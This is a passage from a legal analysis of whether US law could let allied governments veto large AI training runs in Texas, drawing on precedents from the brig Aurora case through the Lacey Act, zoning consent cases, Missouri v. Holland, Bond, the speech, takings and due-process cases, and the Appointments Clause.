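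The brig *Aurora* left Liverpool in December and reached New Orleans that February. Officials there seized her cargo. In *The Cargo of the Brig Aurora, Burnside, claimant, v. United States* (1813), the claimant's lawyer argued that Congress had given a presidential proclamation the force of a law. He complained that nobody could have known before February 2 whether the ban would take effect, because Britain might have changed its policy on the last day. The opposing lawyer replied that Congress had only prescribed how to prove a fact. The Supreme Court saw no reason why Congress could not revive the ban "either expressly or conditionally," and said hardly anything more on the point.

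Britain's failure to act for three months had therefore made it illegal for Americans to import British goods. Madison had made a finding about France, and the statute did not require a separate one about Britain. His finding was doubtful, because Napoleon's government had attached conditions to its promise and French officials kept seizing American ships, but the Court did not consider whether he was right.

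The Tariff Act of 1890 left more to the President. It let in sugar, molasses, coffee, tea and hides free of duty. But if the President found that a country exporting these goods imposed duties on American products that he deemed "reciprocally unequal and unreasonable," he had to suspend free entry for as long as he thought just. Congress fixed the duties that would then apply, such as three cents a pound on coffee and ten cents on tea. The importers who sued in *Field v. Clark* (1892) dealt in woolens, silks and cottons. They challenged this section hoping that the whole act, including the duties on their cloth, would be struck down with it.

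Their lawyer, W. Wickham Smith, argued that an event "is a fact," and that anyone can tell whether it has happened. But whether a foreign tariff is unreasonable is a matter of judgment, he said, and Congress had left that judgment to the President. The majority answered that Congress itself had decided what would follow a "named contingency." The President only ascertained whether it had occurred, and he had to act if it had. His only discretion was over how long the suspension lasted.

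The majority also relied on almost a century of similar statutes. One, from 1874, let the President suspend American consular courts in Egypt once he had satisfactory information that new tribunals there would treat Americans fairly. President Grant did so in 1876, which put Americans in Egypt under courts with foreign judges, much like those Attorney General Wirt had objected to in 1818.

Two justices thought the tariff provision unconstitutional. In their view, Congress had defined the event in 1810 and left Madison only to determine whether it had happened, whereas the 1890 act let the President decide what counted as fair. Their description of the President's role was more realistic than the majority's. Their objection would carry less weight today, because since 1928 the Court has openly allowed Congress to leave such judgments to officials if it gives them an intelligible principle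 to follow.

In both cases, the foreign governments were setting general policy, not deciding whether a particular American merchant could land a particular cargo. Britain and France were making policy about neutral shipping, and the sugar-exporting countries were setting their own tariffs. The President, rather than a foreign government, also officially found the fact that triggered each law.

### Crimes defined by foreign wildlife law

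The Lacey Act, which Congress first passed in 1900, uses foreign law to define an American crime. It forbids importing, selling or buying fish or wildlife taken in violation of foreign law, and in 2008 Congress extended it to plants taken in violation of certain foreign laws. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew, or with due care should have known, of the illegality.

In April 1986 the Coast Guard found Sixto Rioseco fishing near Cay Sal Bank, in waters where the United States recognized the Bahamas' fishing rights. He had no Bahamian license, and it was his fourth violation of the Act. A jury convicted him of offenses that included possessing illegally caught fish with intent to sell them. He argued that Congress had given its legislative power to foreign governments. In *U.S. v. Rioseco* (1988), the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Congress had delegated no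 power. Congress had set the policy and the penalties itself, and the breach of Bahamian law only identified which fish it had excluded from commerce.

Other appeals courts had already reached the same result. In *United States v. Molt* (1979), a case about reptiles smuggled from Fiji and Papua New Guinea, the Third Circuit called the illegal taking "simply a fact" in the description of the contraband. Congress could likewise admit only wine with an official foreign label. *U.S. v. Lee* (1991) arose from an undercover deal for 500 metric tons of salmon that Taiwanese squid boats had caught illegally. The defendants pointed out that a foreign government could define an element of the crime however it liked, without the guidance Congress must give when it delegates power. The Ninth Circuit replied that courts look to foreign law only to see whether the Act is triggered, and then apply the Act.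 Congress had therefore delegated no power and did not need to give guidance.

This reasoning does not fully answer the fishermen's main argument, that letting Taiwan define the element amounted to delegation. But Congress made a real choice of its own when it closed the American market to poached wildlife. The Supreme Court has not ruled on the question.

Courts read "foreign law" in the Lacey Act broadly. In *United States v. 594,464 Pounds of Salmon* (1989), the Ninth Circuit held that the term covered a Taiwanese trade board's rule against exporting salmon without a permit. Larkin (2013), a legal researcher at the conservative Heritage Foundation, told a House committee that courts had also accepted Pakistani government orders and foreign rules that carried only civil penalties. In a Heritage report (2014) against treating Americans as criminals for breaking foreign laws, he argued that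 the Act takes a good idea to unreasonable lengths.

A detail in *Molt* is the best precedent here for an allied veto. Papua New Guinea prohibited the export of most animals without an administrator's permission, so a refusal could make an American's shipment contraband under US law. The Third Circuit did not object to this.

Still, the administrator was deciding which animals could leave Papua New Guinea. The Bahamian license covered fishing in Bahamian waters, and the Taiwanese rule in *Lee* covered Taiwanese boats. In each case the foreign law governed conduct abroad, and Congress decided what to do about the proceeds. The allies in the hypothetical case would instead be licensing work in Texas. Congress could much more easily defend a statute forbidding the company to use chips exported from Japan in breach of Japanese law.

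American courts also decide for themselves what the foreign law means. The judges in *Molt* relied on expert testimony to interpret the foreign rules and concluded that Fiji's was a customs measure that did not count. In *United States v. McNab* (2003), a case about Honduran lobsters, the Eleventh Circuit upheld convictions even though the Honduran government had changed its position on whether its own rules were valid. The Justice Department defended that result in its *Brief for the United States in Opposition* when the importers asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. An allied ministry's refusal to allow AI training would give an American judge almost nothing to interpret.

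In *United States v. Sharpnack* (1958), the Supreme Court allowed state law to define federal crimes on federal land. The statute it upheld punishes many acts there if the surrounding state would punish them, and it automatically adopts the state's later changes. But states have a place in the constitutional system that allies such as Britain and Japan do not. State legislators also have to live with the rules they write, because the same rules apply in the rest of the state.

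### Neighbors with a veto

Disputes over building permits are closer to the Texas case because they concern an outsider's power over what an owner does on its land.

Richmond, Virginia, let the owners of two thirds of the property along one side of a block demand a building line that no new house could cross. A city committee then had to draw the line between five and 30 feet from the street. A man named Eubank already had a permit for a brick house when his neighbors made their demand in January 1909. The committee set the line at about 14 feet, and a court fined him $25 because his bay window extended about three feet past it. The Supreme Court reversed in *Eubank v. City of Richmond* (1912) because the city had given some owners control over another's property without any standard, so they could act "solely for their own interest or even capriciously." This violated the Fourteenth Amendment's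 Due Process Clause, which binds states and cities, and the Fifth Amendment has a similar clause that binds the federal government.

Chicago prohibited billboards of more than 12 square feet on residential blocks unless the owners of most of the frontage consented in writing. An advertising company argued that this left it at the mercy of the neighbors. In *Thomas Cusack Co. v. City of Chicago* (1917), the Court called the argument frivolous. Without the consent provision the ban would have been absolute, so the provision could only help the company. Chicago's neighbors could only remove a restriction, unlike Richmond's neighbors in *Eubank*, who had imposed one. Justice Joseph McKenna, who had written the *Eubank* opinion, dissented.

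The third case came from Seattle, where a trust company housed about 14 elderly poor people and wanted to put up a new building for 30. The zoning ordinance permitted such a home if the owners of two thirds of the property within 400 feet consented. The company did not get their consent, and the city refused a permit. The Court struck down the requirement in *Washington ex rel. Seattle Title Trust Co. v. Roberge* (1928). The city had shown that it thought these homes suited the district by providing for them in the ordinance. The neighbors could block one for selfish reasons, and they had no standard to apply, no official duty and no review of their decision.

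Seattle's ordinance prohibited every use it did not list, so neighbors who consented were waiving a restriction, as in Chicago. Seattle still lost, because the Court considered billboards liable to be offensive but saw nothing to suggest that the home would bother anyone. In *The NIMBY Filibuster*, Hersh (2025) concludes from the three decisions that a city may not let a narrow group impose new restrictions on land, and may let it waive existing ones only if the use is inherently offensive.

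Critics think the line between imposing and waiving is mostly a matter of wording. *Should Your Property Rights Be Subject to Your Neighbor's Veto?* (2021), an article from the Institute for Justice, a law firm that defends property owners, gives the example of short-term rentals. One town allows them unless the neighbors object, and another bans them unless the neighbors consent. Under *Cusack* alone, only the town with the ban would win in court, although both give neighbors the same power. The article proposes that courts instead consider whether the use is a nuisance.

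The criticism is largely right, but the two rules differ when the neighbors say nothing. Modern courts have not settled the matter. The article describes a Washington, D.C., law that prohibited owners from converting apartments to condominiums without the tenants' consent. In 1984 a panel of the federal appeals court thought this kind of delegation unconstitutional, but in 1988 a different panel upheld it as a waiver.

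### A ban with consent, or a permission with refusal

Congress could write the Texas rule either way. If a statute allowed runs above 10²⁶ FLOP unless two of the three allies objected, the company could lawfully start a run at any time before those objections arrived. The allies would be imposing the restriction, as the neighbors did in Richmond. If the statute instead banned all such runs but let two of the allies lift the ban by consenting, the company would be in the same position as the billboard company, because it could not start a run that large without the allies' consent.

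A lawyer drafting an allied veto would choose the ban. The ban also gives the allies more power, because their silence would stop a training run that the other statute would let go ahead.

*Roberge* leaves the ban open to challenge. A court would ask whether Congress considers large training runs harmful or accepts them subject to someone else's approval, as Seattle accepted homes for the elderly. If the government expected the allies to approve most runs, the ban would look like a consent requirement worded as a ban. Chicago had evidence of fires, rubbish and crime around billboards. Congress would need comparable evidence about AI, but most of the harm would depend on what someone did with the finished model.

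The company could win its lawsuit and still be unable to train. In *Roberge*, the Court struck out the consent requirement and held that the trust company must get its permit. But if a court struck out only the allies' power to consent, the ban might survive, and the company would have no way to get permission. Congress could specify in advance whether the ban would survive. Keeping it would support the claim that the allies merely waive a restriction, while letting all runs become legal would make the allies look like its source.

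Another option is to let someone override a refusal. In 20 states, neighbors can file a protest that means a rezoning needs a supermajority of the local government to pass. In Austin, Texas, such protests blocked a citywide rezoning that the council had preliminarily approved by seven votes to four. According to Hersh, state courts have uniformly held that these protests delegate no power, because a large enough majority can override them. Hersh finds this formalistic, since an objection that is hard to override can still block a project. The state courts' reasoning would still help defend the advisory veto, but that veto would give the allies less power.

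The owners in these cases objected to power in private hands. Allied ministries are governments, but that difference may not help the allies much. Volokh (2023), in *The Myth of the Federal Private Nondelegation Doctrine*, argues that courts should look for specific objectionable features in a delegation, and that the same features can also invalidate a delegation to a public body. The law here is unsettled. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson cited the article in 2025 when she expressed doubt that a separate rule against private delegation exists, as Volokh noted on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025). The Congressional Research Service (2026) describes a split among appeals courts over a private authority that regulates horse racing. On Volokh's approach, a court would ask about standards and review. British ministers have official duties, but they owe them to Britain, and the binding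 veto gives the company no way to appeal.

### Whether a refusal is an event

Under Smith's test in *Field*, an ally's refusal is a better event for a law to depend on than an unreasonable tariff, because checking whether Japan has sent a letter of refusal doesn't require good judgment.

But Smith's test leaves out what Congress had decided in advance. Congress identified the foreign conduct that mattered to it, which was interference with American shipping in 1810 and unfair tariffs in 1890. A statute that forbids a training run whenever two allies refuse would identify only who decides, not any conduct or danger. The majority in *Field* adopted an Ohio judge's distinction between the power to make a law, which involves discretion about what the law will be, and discretion in carrying it out. An unlimited veto looks much more like the power to make a law.

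British naval orders also mattered to American merchants whether or not Congress acted, and foreign tariffs and Bahamian fishing licenses likewise had effects apart from American law. An allied refusal under the binding veto would have only the effect American law gave it. The law of wills similarly lets a testator leave money to whoever works for them at death, because people hire and fire staff for reasons unrelated to their wills. No court appears to have made such independent effects the test for contingent legislation, but that test fits the older cases fairly well.

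Written criteria would bring the veto closer to *Field*. For example, a statute could let the allies object only if a developer had failed a specified safety test. The allies would report what they had found, and the Secretary of Commerce would check the report and publish a finding, as presidents did by proclamation. The Secretary would have to be free to reject a report that the evidence did not support. Otherwise the Secretary would be a "mere automatic register," as the Court in *Cusack* described Richmond's street committee.

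Congress could also make American law depend on the allies' own laws. It could ban training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP in the United States for as long as Britain and Japan enforced the same limit at home, and have the President proclaim when either stopped. This would closely resemble the statute of 1810. It would give the allies influence, because they could bring the American ban into force by adopting their own and end it by repealing theirs. But they would have to accept the same limit themselves, and they could not stop one worrying run in Texas while other companies went ahead with runs of the same size.

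## How far a treaty can regulate activity inside the United States, from 1920

Congress could pass a statute of that kind under its existing powers, such as its power over foreign commerce. A treaty can sometimes add to those powers, as the federal government learned when it tried to regulate hunting, which many lawyers at the time thought only the states could regulate.

### The bird treaty

In 1913 Congress restricted the hunting of migratory birds. Two federal district courts struck the law down, reasoning that each state owned the wild birds inside its borders on behalf of its people. In August 1916 the government made a treaty with Britain, which still acted for Canada. The treaty set closed seasons for hunting, and each country promised to adopt or propose the laws needed to carry it out. Congress then passed the Migratory Bird Treaty Act of 1918, which made it illegal to kill, capture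 or sell the birds except as the Secretary of Agriculture's regulations allowed.

Missouri sued a federal game warden, Ray Holland, to stop him from enforcing the act. Its lawyers argued that Congress could not use a treaty to acquire a power that the Constitution reserved to the states. Otherwise, they said, the President and the Senate could regulate a state's elections or even give away its territory.

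The Supreme Court rejected this argument by seven votes to two in *Missouri v. Holland* (1920). Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that the Constitution expressly gives the federal government power to make treaties, so the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states only the powers not given to the federal government, did not by itself make the treaty invalid. If the treaty was valid, so was the statute, because Article I lets Congress pass laws "necessary and proper" for carrying out federal powers. Holmes thought birds were a suitable subject for a treaty because a bird in Missouri might be a thousand miles away within a week, so no country could protect them alone.

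A treaty can therefore support a law that Congress might otherwise have no power to pass. Holmes accepted that the treaty power had limits but did not say how far it went. He noted that this treaty broke no prohibition in the Constitution, but he also called it an open question whether a valid treaty needed anything more than the formal steps for making one. Critics quoted that remark for decades.

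Congress hardly needs this extra power to regulate AI training. Article I lets it regulate interstate and foreign commerce, and since 1937 the Supreme Court has usually read that power broadly. In *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), the Court upheld a penalty on an Ohio farmer who had grown more wheat than federal law allowed, much of it for his own animals. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), it let Congress prohibit homegrown medical marijuana because home growing could affect the national market. The company in Texas buys chips from outside the state and sells access to its models across the country. Even a university that trained a large model only for its own research would probably lose a challenge to federal regulation under *Raich*.

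*Holland* is also a weak precedent for the part of an allied veto that is in doubt, which is letting a foreign government decide whether a particular activity inside the United States may go ahead. The bird treaty fixed the closed seasons, and an American cabinet officer wrote the regulations. Nobody in Canada had authority to decide whether a particular person in Missouri could hunt.

### The Bricker Amendment

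*Holland* drew political opposition after the Second World War, when the United Nations began drafting human rights treaties. Frank Holman, a former president of the American Bar Association, warned that such treaties could rewrite American law on education and labor. Southern Democrats feared that such a treaty might let Congress pass civil rights laws. John Foster Dulles, then a private lawyer, said in April 1952 that treaties "can override the Constitution," according to Time's *The Bricker Amendment*.

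John Bricker, a Republican senator from Ohio, proposed a series of constitutional amendments starting in 1951. Two of his drafts would have come close to prohibiting an allied veto. The draft of February 1952 would have stopped any treaty or executive agreement from giving a foreign power or international organization the legislative, executive or judicial powers that the Constitution gives to Congress, the President and the courts. The draft of January 1953, Senate Joint Resolution 1, would have prohibited treaties that let a foreign power or international organization "supervise, control, or adjudicate" citizens' constitutional rights inside the United States or any other matter "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of the United States."

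The binding veto in Texas would almost certainly have violated the first draft. It would probably have violated the second too, although the allies could have argued that dangerous AI is not a domestic matter.

President Eisenhower's Attorney General, Herbert Brownell, opposed the 1953 draft in *Statement by Honorable Herbert Brownell, Jr.* (1953), his testimony to a Senate committee. He listed arrangements that the clause on foreign control might destroy. One was the commission on boundary waters, which he said had "ultimate approving power" over dams and diversions. Another was a drug protocol that let the World Health Organization add newly discovered drugs to a list of addictive drugs. The member countries then had to limit the manufacture and distribution of the added drugs.

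Brownell's most relevant example for AI was a plan that the United States proposed in 1946 and the Soviet Union rejected. An international agency would have owned or managed all atomic activities that could threaten world security, and would have inspected and licensed the rest. Brownell thought the amendment would clearly have prohibited the inspections. An American government was thus once willing to let an international body license a dangerous technology on American soil. But the plan never became a treaty, so neither the Senate nor a court had to decide whether the Constitution allowed it.

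Bricker's supporters did not want to depend on the good judgment of whoever was President or in the Senate. Brownell replied that a treaty as bad as the ones they feared would never get two thirds of the Senate, and that courts would refuse to enforce a treaty that violated the Bill of Rights. Supporters asked why, in that case, the Constitution should not say so plainly. Brownell answered that nobody had found wording that would do this without damaging the power to make ordinary treaties. The government would also be unable to waive a constitutional ban when it needed to.

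In June 1953 the Senate Judiciary Committee approved a version without the clause on foreign control. It would have overturned *Holland* by giving treaties domestic effect only through legislation "which would be valid in the absence of treaty." On February 25, 1954, the Senate rejected a revised text from Bricker by 50 votes to 42. The next day it voted on a milder substitute by Walter George, a Democrat from Georgia. George's text would have made any international agreement void if it conflicted with the Constitution, and required an act of Congress before an agreement other than a treaty could become domestic law. The vote was 60 to 31 in favor, one short of two thirds. Dulles, by then Secretary of State, had written a month earlier that he liked this text "very well" (Dulles, *The Secretary of State to the Department of State*, 1954), but the administration opposed it.

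The defeat is poor evidence that the Senate approved of foreign control over domestic matters. Neither text that failed in February contained the clause that would have banned such control, and nearly two thirds of the senators voting wanted some new limit on international agreements. *Movement for the Bricker Amendment*, a master's thesis from 1980, attributes the outcome largely to Eisenhower's opposition. But Eisenhower did not think treaties could override the Constitution, and he told reporters in July 1953 that he would support an amendment that said only this, according to a State Department *Editorial Note* on the press conference. The failure of an amendment did not make an allied veto lawful if the Constitution already forbids one.

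The debate is better evidence of what people at the time thought the existing Constitution allowed. Bricker wanted to prohibit foreign control because he believed treaties could create it, and Brownell wanted to keep arrangements he regarded as valid. A court might give some weight to Brownell's acceptance, as Attorney General, of Canadian votes on American dams. But he was arguing against an amendment and did not have to explain how those votes fit with the rules on appointments or delegation.

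### What a treaty cannot do

Three years after the Senate vote, the Supreme Court addressed the fear that treaties could override individual rights. Clarice Covert had killed her husband, an American sergeant, at an air base in England, and Dorothy Smith had killed hers, an Army officer, in Japan. Military courts convicted both women without the jury a civilian court would have provided. The government relied in part on agreements in which Britain and Japan let American military courts try such cases.

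The Court ruled for the women in *Reid v. Covert* (1957). Justice Hugo Black wrote that no agreement with a foreign country can free Congress or any other part of the government from the Constitution's restraints. He answered Holmes's remark about formal steps by explaining that the Constitution describes treaties differently from statutes only because the framers wanted treaties made before 1789 to remain in force. Black's opinion lacked a majority, since three justices joined it and two others agreed with the result on the narrower ground that these were capital cases, but courts and scholars have treated its principle as settled.

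Black left *Holland* in place, pointing out that the bird treaty had not conflicted with any specific provision of the Constitution. A treaty can therefore regulate matters that states would otherwise control, but it cannot take away a right to a jury or to free speech. Justia's *Constitutional Limitations on the Treaty Power*, a legal reference work, notes that the Supreme Court apparently has never held a treaty unconstitutional. A company in Texas could more easily challenge the statute that carried out the treaty.

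To challenge foreign control, the company might also quote *Geofroy v. Riggs* (1890), a dispute over a French family's inheritance in Washington. The Court said in passing that the treaty power does not extend to "a change in the character of the government," but no court has turned that phrase into a usable test. The United States has accepted foreign votes on dams since 1909, so it would be difficult to argue that a veto over one industry changes the character of its government.

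*Boos v. Barry* (1988) applied the same principle to speech about foreign governments. Michael Boos and two others wanted to protest outside the Soviet and Nicaraguan embassies, but a District of Columbia law banned signs within 500 feet of an embassy if they tended to bring its government into "public odium" or "public disrepute." The government defended the law partly by citing a treaty that required it to protect the dignity of foreign embassies. The Court answered that a duty under international law is not automatically a strong enough reason to restrict speech. It struck down the ban on signs because Congress had protected diplomats from intimidation in the rest of the country without banning critical signs. The Court upheld a separate provision on crowds, which a lower court had limited to gatherings that threatened an embassy's security or peace.

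Under *Boos*, the United States would have to show that stopping the training run was important enough to justify an allied veto and that a less restrictive rule would not work. Having promised Japan the veto would not be enough by itself.

### A chemical weapon on a doorknob

The latest serious challenge to *Holland* arose from the prosecution of Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania. After Bond learned that her friend Myrlinda Haynes was pregnant by Bond's husband, she spread toxic chemicals on Haynes's car, mailbox and doorknob at least 24 times. Haynes usually noticed the chemicals and suffered only a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the statute that carries out the international ban on chemical weapons, and a judge sentenced her to six years in prison.

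All nine justices agreed in *Bond v. United States* (2014) that the conviction could not stand, but they disagreed about why. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six, held that the statute did not cover an ordinary local assault. Congress must be clear when it wants to take over a kind of crime that states normally prosecute, and he did not think it had been. Since this decided the case, he did not reconsider *Holland*.

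Justice Antonin Scalia thought the statute plainly covered Bond and that Congress had no power to pass it in that form. He read the Necessary and Proper Clause as letting Congress help the President make treaties, for instance by paying negotiators, but not as letting it carry out a treaty on a subject outside its other powers. Justice Clarence Thomas argued separately that treaties may govern only dealings with other countries, not purely domestic affairs, and Justice Samuel Alito would have limited treaties to matters of legitimate international concern. Under Scalia's or Thomas's position, *Holland* would support little or no regulation of purely local conduct.

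A statute on AI training could probably survive all four opinions. It would satisfy Roberts if it named the computing threshold and said clearly that it applied to private companies. Congress's commerce power would answer Scalia's objection. Thomas and Alito might still ask whether training in Texas is an international matter, but AI models cross borders far more easily than the chemicals in Bond's case did. Government lawyers should make the commerce argument, though. They had given it up earlier in that case and then had to rely on the treaty.

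### Training and publishing as speech

Courts have not decided whether the First Amendment protects AI training. In *Governing AI R&D*, a study of how companies might challenge AI licensing in court, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that the amendment probably protects training algorithms but not a model's weights, the numbers that make up most of its parameters. Engineers write algorithms that other engineers can read and discuss, but they don't discuss a model's trillions of weights individually.

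They draw partly on the case of Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish encryption code without an export license. The Ninth Circuit sided with him in 1999 because cryptographers use source code to exchange ideas. It later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so the decision is not binding precedent. It is equally uncertain whether a model's output is speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

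Under a veto over training, the company could still publish its algorithms and describe its plans, and the allies would prevent it only from running the computation. The company's better argument is that a model is a tool for producing speech, like a printing press. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. But that tax singled out the press, while a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP applies equally to a chatbot and a weather model.

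A court would therefore probably treat a limit on the size of training runs as content-neutral, meaning that it applies regardless of what anyone says. The government would need an important reason for the limit and could not burden much more speech than necessary. The Supreme Court used this test in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), which concerned a law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market. The Court assumed that the law affected speech but unanimously upheld it because of the data that China could collect. A limit on the size of training runs would also have a good chance of passing. The result would be different if an ally refused to allow a run because it disliked what the model might say about the ally's government.

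The allies' unlimited discretion is harder to defend than the computing threshold. Mark and Scher explain that a license for speech needs clear standards, a prompt decision and review by a court, and that the government must justify any denial. They treat content-neutral licensing as exempt from these safeguards, which goes a little too far. *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) relaxed the procedures for park permits but still required standards that a court could use to review a refusal. If training counts as speech at all, the binding veto would probably fail even if the threshold was valid, because the veto offers neither standards nor an appeal.

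Publication would receive stronger protection. If the allies let the run finish but could then forbid the company to explain how it trained the model, this would be a prior restraint, an order that stops speech before it happens. In the Pentagon Papers case, *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage."

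Mark and Scher found only one case in which a court had directly considered research that is secret from the moment someone creates it. In 1979 a judge in Wisconsin stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. Mark and Scher think the government would need hard evidence of danger to stop AI researchers from publishing in the same way.

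Mark and Scher are more optimistic about restricting the release of a model's weights, even if a court regards weights as speech. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let Congress prohibit training terrorist groups in peaceful dispute resolution without proof that the groups were about to attack. Mark and Scher argue by analogy that a freely available model could give dangerous people abilities they lack. An allied veto can avoid most of this dispute by covering only training, because a company that never trained a model has no weights to release.

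### What hearing the company could demand

Due process under the Fifth Amendment normally requires notice, a chance to answer and an impartial decision-maker. These protections apply to decisions about particular people much more than to general rules. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), property owners were entitled to a hearing on how much each had to pay for a new street. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), owners were not entitled to a hearing when Colorado raised the value of all taxable property in Denver by 40 percent.

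A treaty that banned every run above 10²⁶ FLOP would resemble the tax increase, so the company could not insist on a hearing. It could insist on one if its run in Texas were refused, because a refusal aimed at that particular run would resemble the bill for the street.

The company would still have to show that it was losing something the law protects. Mark and Scher doubt that courts would recognize an interest in developing a model that does not yet exist. They rely on *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), in which a professor on a one-year contract had no right to a hearing when the university declined to renew it. They advise Congress to define exactly when a developer acquires an entitlement, and to let licenses expire unless the company renews them.

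Their advice works best for a ban that the allies may lift. The company can then only hope for permission, particularly if the statute doesn't require the allies to consent. If training runs are lawful until two allies object, the company already has permission, and an objection takes it away. In either case, the company owns its chips and data center, so it has more to protect than the professor had.

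*Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014) would help it. The President, citing national security, had ordered a company with Chinese owners to sell wind-farm projects it had bought near a Navy site in Oregon. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that the company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it before losing its property. The court did not decide whether the President was right about the danger.

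An allied veto makes such a hearing difficult to provide. The Fifth Amendment does not bind the British government, and an American judge cannot easily order a ministry in London to explain its decision. But when an American statute makes a British refusal enforceable in Texas, American officials carry out the deprivation, so Congress probably could not avoid the due process requirement by placing the decision abroad.

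The allies might not be impartial either. Britain and Japan have AI companies of their own, which would benefit if an American competitor could not train its next model. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and a majority of miners set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. The Court objected in part that the law gave some businesses power over others with opposing interests. *Carter* concerned private parties rather than governments, and countries often make decisions that help their own industries. Still, the American company could make a good case that it should not need a permit from the government of a competitor's country.

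Extradition suggests a way to repair the veto. As Brownell noted, the United States can send an American citizen to be tried abroad under foreign law. An American judge must normally first find enough evidence to support the charge, and the Secretary of State makes the final decision. Similarly, before accepting an allied refusal, the Secretary of Commerce could give the company an unclassified summary of the allies' reasons and hear its answer. If the danger was urgent, the government could temporarily stop a training run before the hearing. Mark and Scher compare this to seizing diseased food, which the Supreme Court has allowed officials to do first and justify later.

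The allies would lose the final decision, as they would with the advisory veto, but Congress could limit that loss by letting the Secretary overrule their refusal only on narrow grounds.

### Whether a refusal takes property

Brownell told senators in 1953 that a treaty cannot let the government take private property without paying for it, citing *Brown v. Duchesne* (1857). An allied veto is therefore still subject to the Takings Clause, although blocking a training run may not violate it. Mark and Scher do not fully analyze takings, but they warn that the government might owe a developer compensation for money it had already invested.

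When a rule restricts the use of property without seizing it, courts usually apply *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). They consider how much the owner loses, whether the owner invested with a reasonable expectation of that use, and what kind of government action caused the loss. In that case, the Supreme Court let New York City stop the owner of Grand Central Terminal from building an office tower above it, partly because the terminal could still earn money.

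The company in Texas would be in a similar position, because it could still use the same chips for smaller runs, let customers use its existing models, or rent out the machines. *Andrus v. Allard* (1979) is even less helpful to the company. Traders in that case owned old artifacts that contained feathers of eagles and other protected birds. Regulations under the Migratory Bird Treaty Act and a separate eagle law barred them from selling the artifacts, even though the birds had died before the laws protected those species. The Supreme Court found no taking, because the traders could still keep, donate or exhibit the artifacts.

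The company could have a stronger claim if it built a data center for one enormous run before Congress passed the statute and two allies then refused the run, because it could say that it had invested under the old rules. Its claim would be weaker if it bought the chips after the statute passed. It would lose even more money if the allies stopped a run halfway through, because it would already have paid for weeks of electricity and computing.

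If a treaty required companies to surrender their chips to a government facility, though, the government would probably have to pay for them. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay when it required farmers to hand over part of their raisin crop. If companies kept ownership and only moved the chips to a monitored site, whether the government had to pay would depend on how much control the companies lost.

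Even a company that won a takings claim would usually get money rather than permission to train. The US Treasury would pay, no matter which allies had refused permission, unless the treaty made them share the cost.

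## Who must be appointed and removable by the President, from 1976

A company that wins a hearing, or even compensation, is still bound by the refusal. It could escape the refusal by showing that the British and Japanese officials who issued it had no lawful authority to decide. The Constitution provides two grounds for that argument. Under the Appointments Clause, the President, a court or the head of a department must appoint certain officials. Under the clause that vests the executive power in the President, the President must be able to control the people who carry out federal law. A court could accept either ground and reject the other.

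### How courts identify an officer

The modern test comes from *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), a dispute over campaign money. In 1974 Congress had set up the Federal Election Commission with six voting members, four chosen by leaders of the House and Senate and two by the President. The commissioners could write rules and sue people who broke the campaign laws. The Supreme Court held that anyone "exercising significant authority pursuant to the laws of the United States" is an officer, and that congressional leaders cannot appoint officers. The commissioners could go on gathering and reporting information, because Congress can do that for itself, but they could not enforce the law.

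A person who exercises government authority is not an officer if the job is only occasional. In *United States v. Germaine* (1879), the Court held that a surgeon whom the government paid to examine pensioners from time to time was not an officer. In *Auffmordt v. Hedden* (1890), it held the same of a merchant whom customs officials had picked to value the goods in a single dispute.

*Lucia v. SEC* (2018) turned this into a formal requirement that an officer hold a "continuing" position. An administrative law judge at the Securities and Exchange Commission had fined Raymond Lucia, who marketed a retirement strategy, $300,000 and barred him from the investment business for life. The commissioners had left the hiring of these judges to their staff. The Supreme Court held that the judges were officers because they had career appointments, duties set by statute and much of the power of a trial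 judge. Lucia got a new hearing before someone else. The Congressional Research Service's *The Appointments Clause* (2026) gives the current test as significant authority and a continuing position.

Courts then ask whether the person is a principal officer, who needs the Senate's consent, or an inferior one. In *Edmond v. United States* (1997), the Court described inferior officers as people whose work a Senate-confirmed official directs and supervises at some level.

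*United States v. Arthrex* (2021) concerned a lack of that supervision. Three administrative patent judges, appointed by the Secretary of Commerce, had ruled against a medical device company's patent, and nobody above them in the executive branch could reverse their decision. The Supreme Court held that inferior officers cannot have such final authority. It left the system in place but let the Director of the Patent and Trademark Office, whom the Senate confirms, review the judges' decisions.

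### The test applied to a British minister

Suppose a British minister holds one of the three keys in the binding version of the Texas veto. The minister's authority is significant, because an American court would enforce the refusal and could penalize the company for ignoring it. Needing a second ally to stop the run does not change this, since a single election commissioner could not act alone either.

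The position is also continuing, because the key would pass from one minister to the next for as long as the treaty lasted. The allies might try to avoid this by naming a different person for each training run, as with the merchant appraiser of 1890. That might work for a truly occasional task. But the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the Constitution, warns in *The Test for Determining “Officer” Status Under the Appointments Clause* (2025) that Congress could not evade the Clause by making a longstanding position expire and renew.

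Since no American official could reverse the minister's refusal, the minister would have to be a principal officer under *Arthrex*. But the President never nominated the minister and the Senate never confirmed the appointment, so the binding veto is unconstitutional if the Appointments Clause applies to foreign officials at all.

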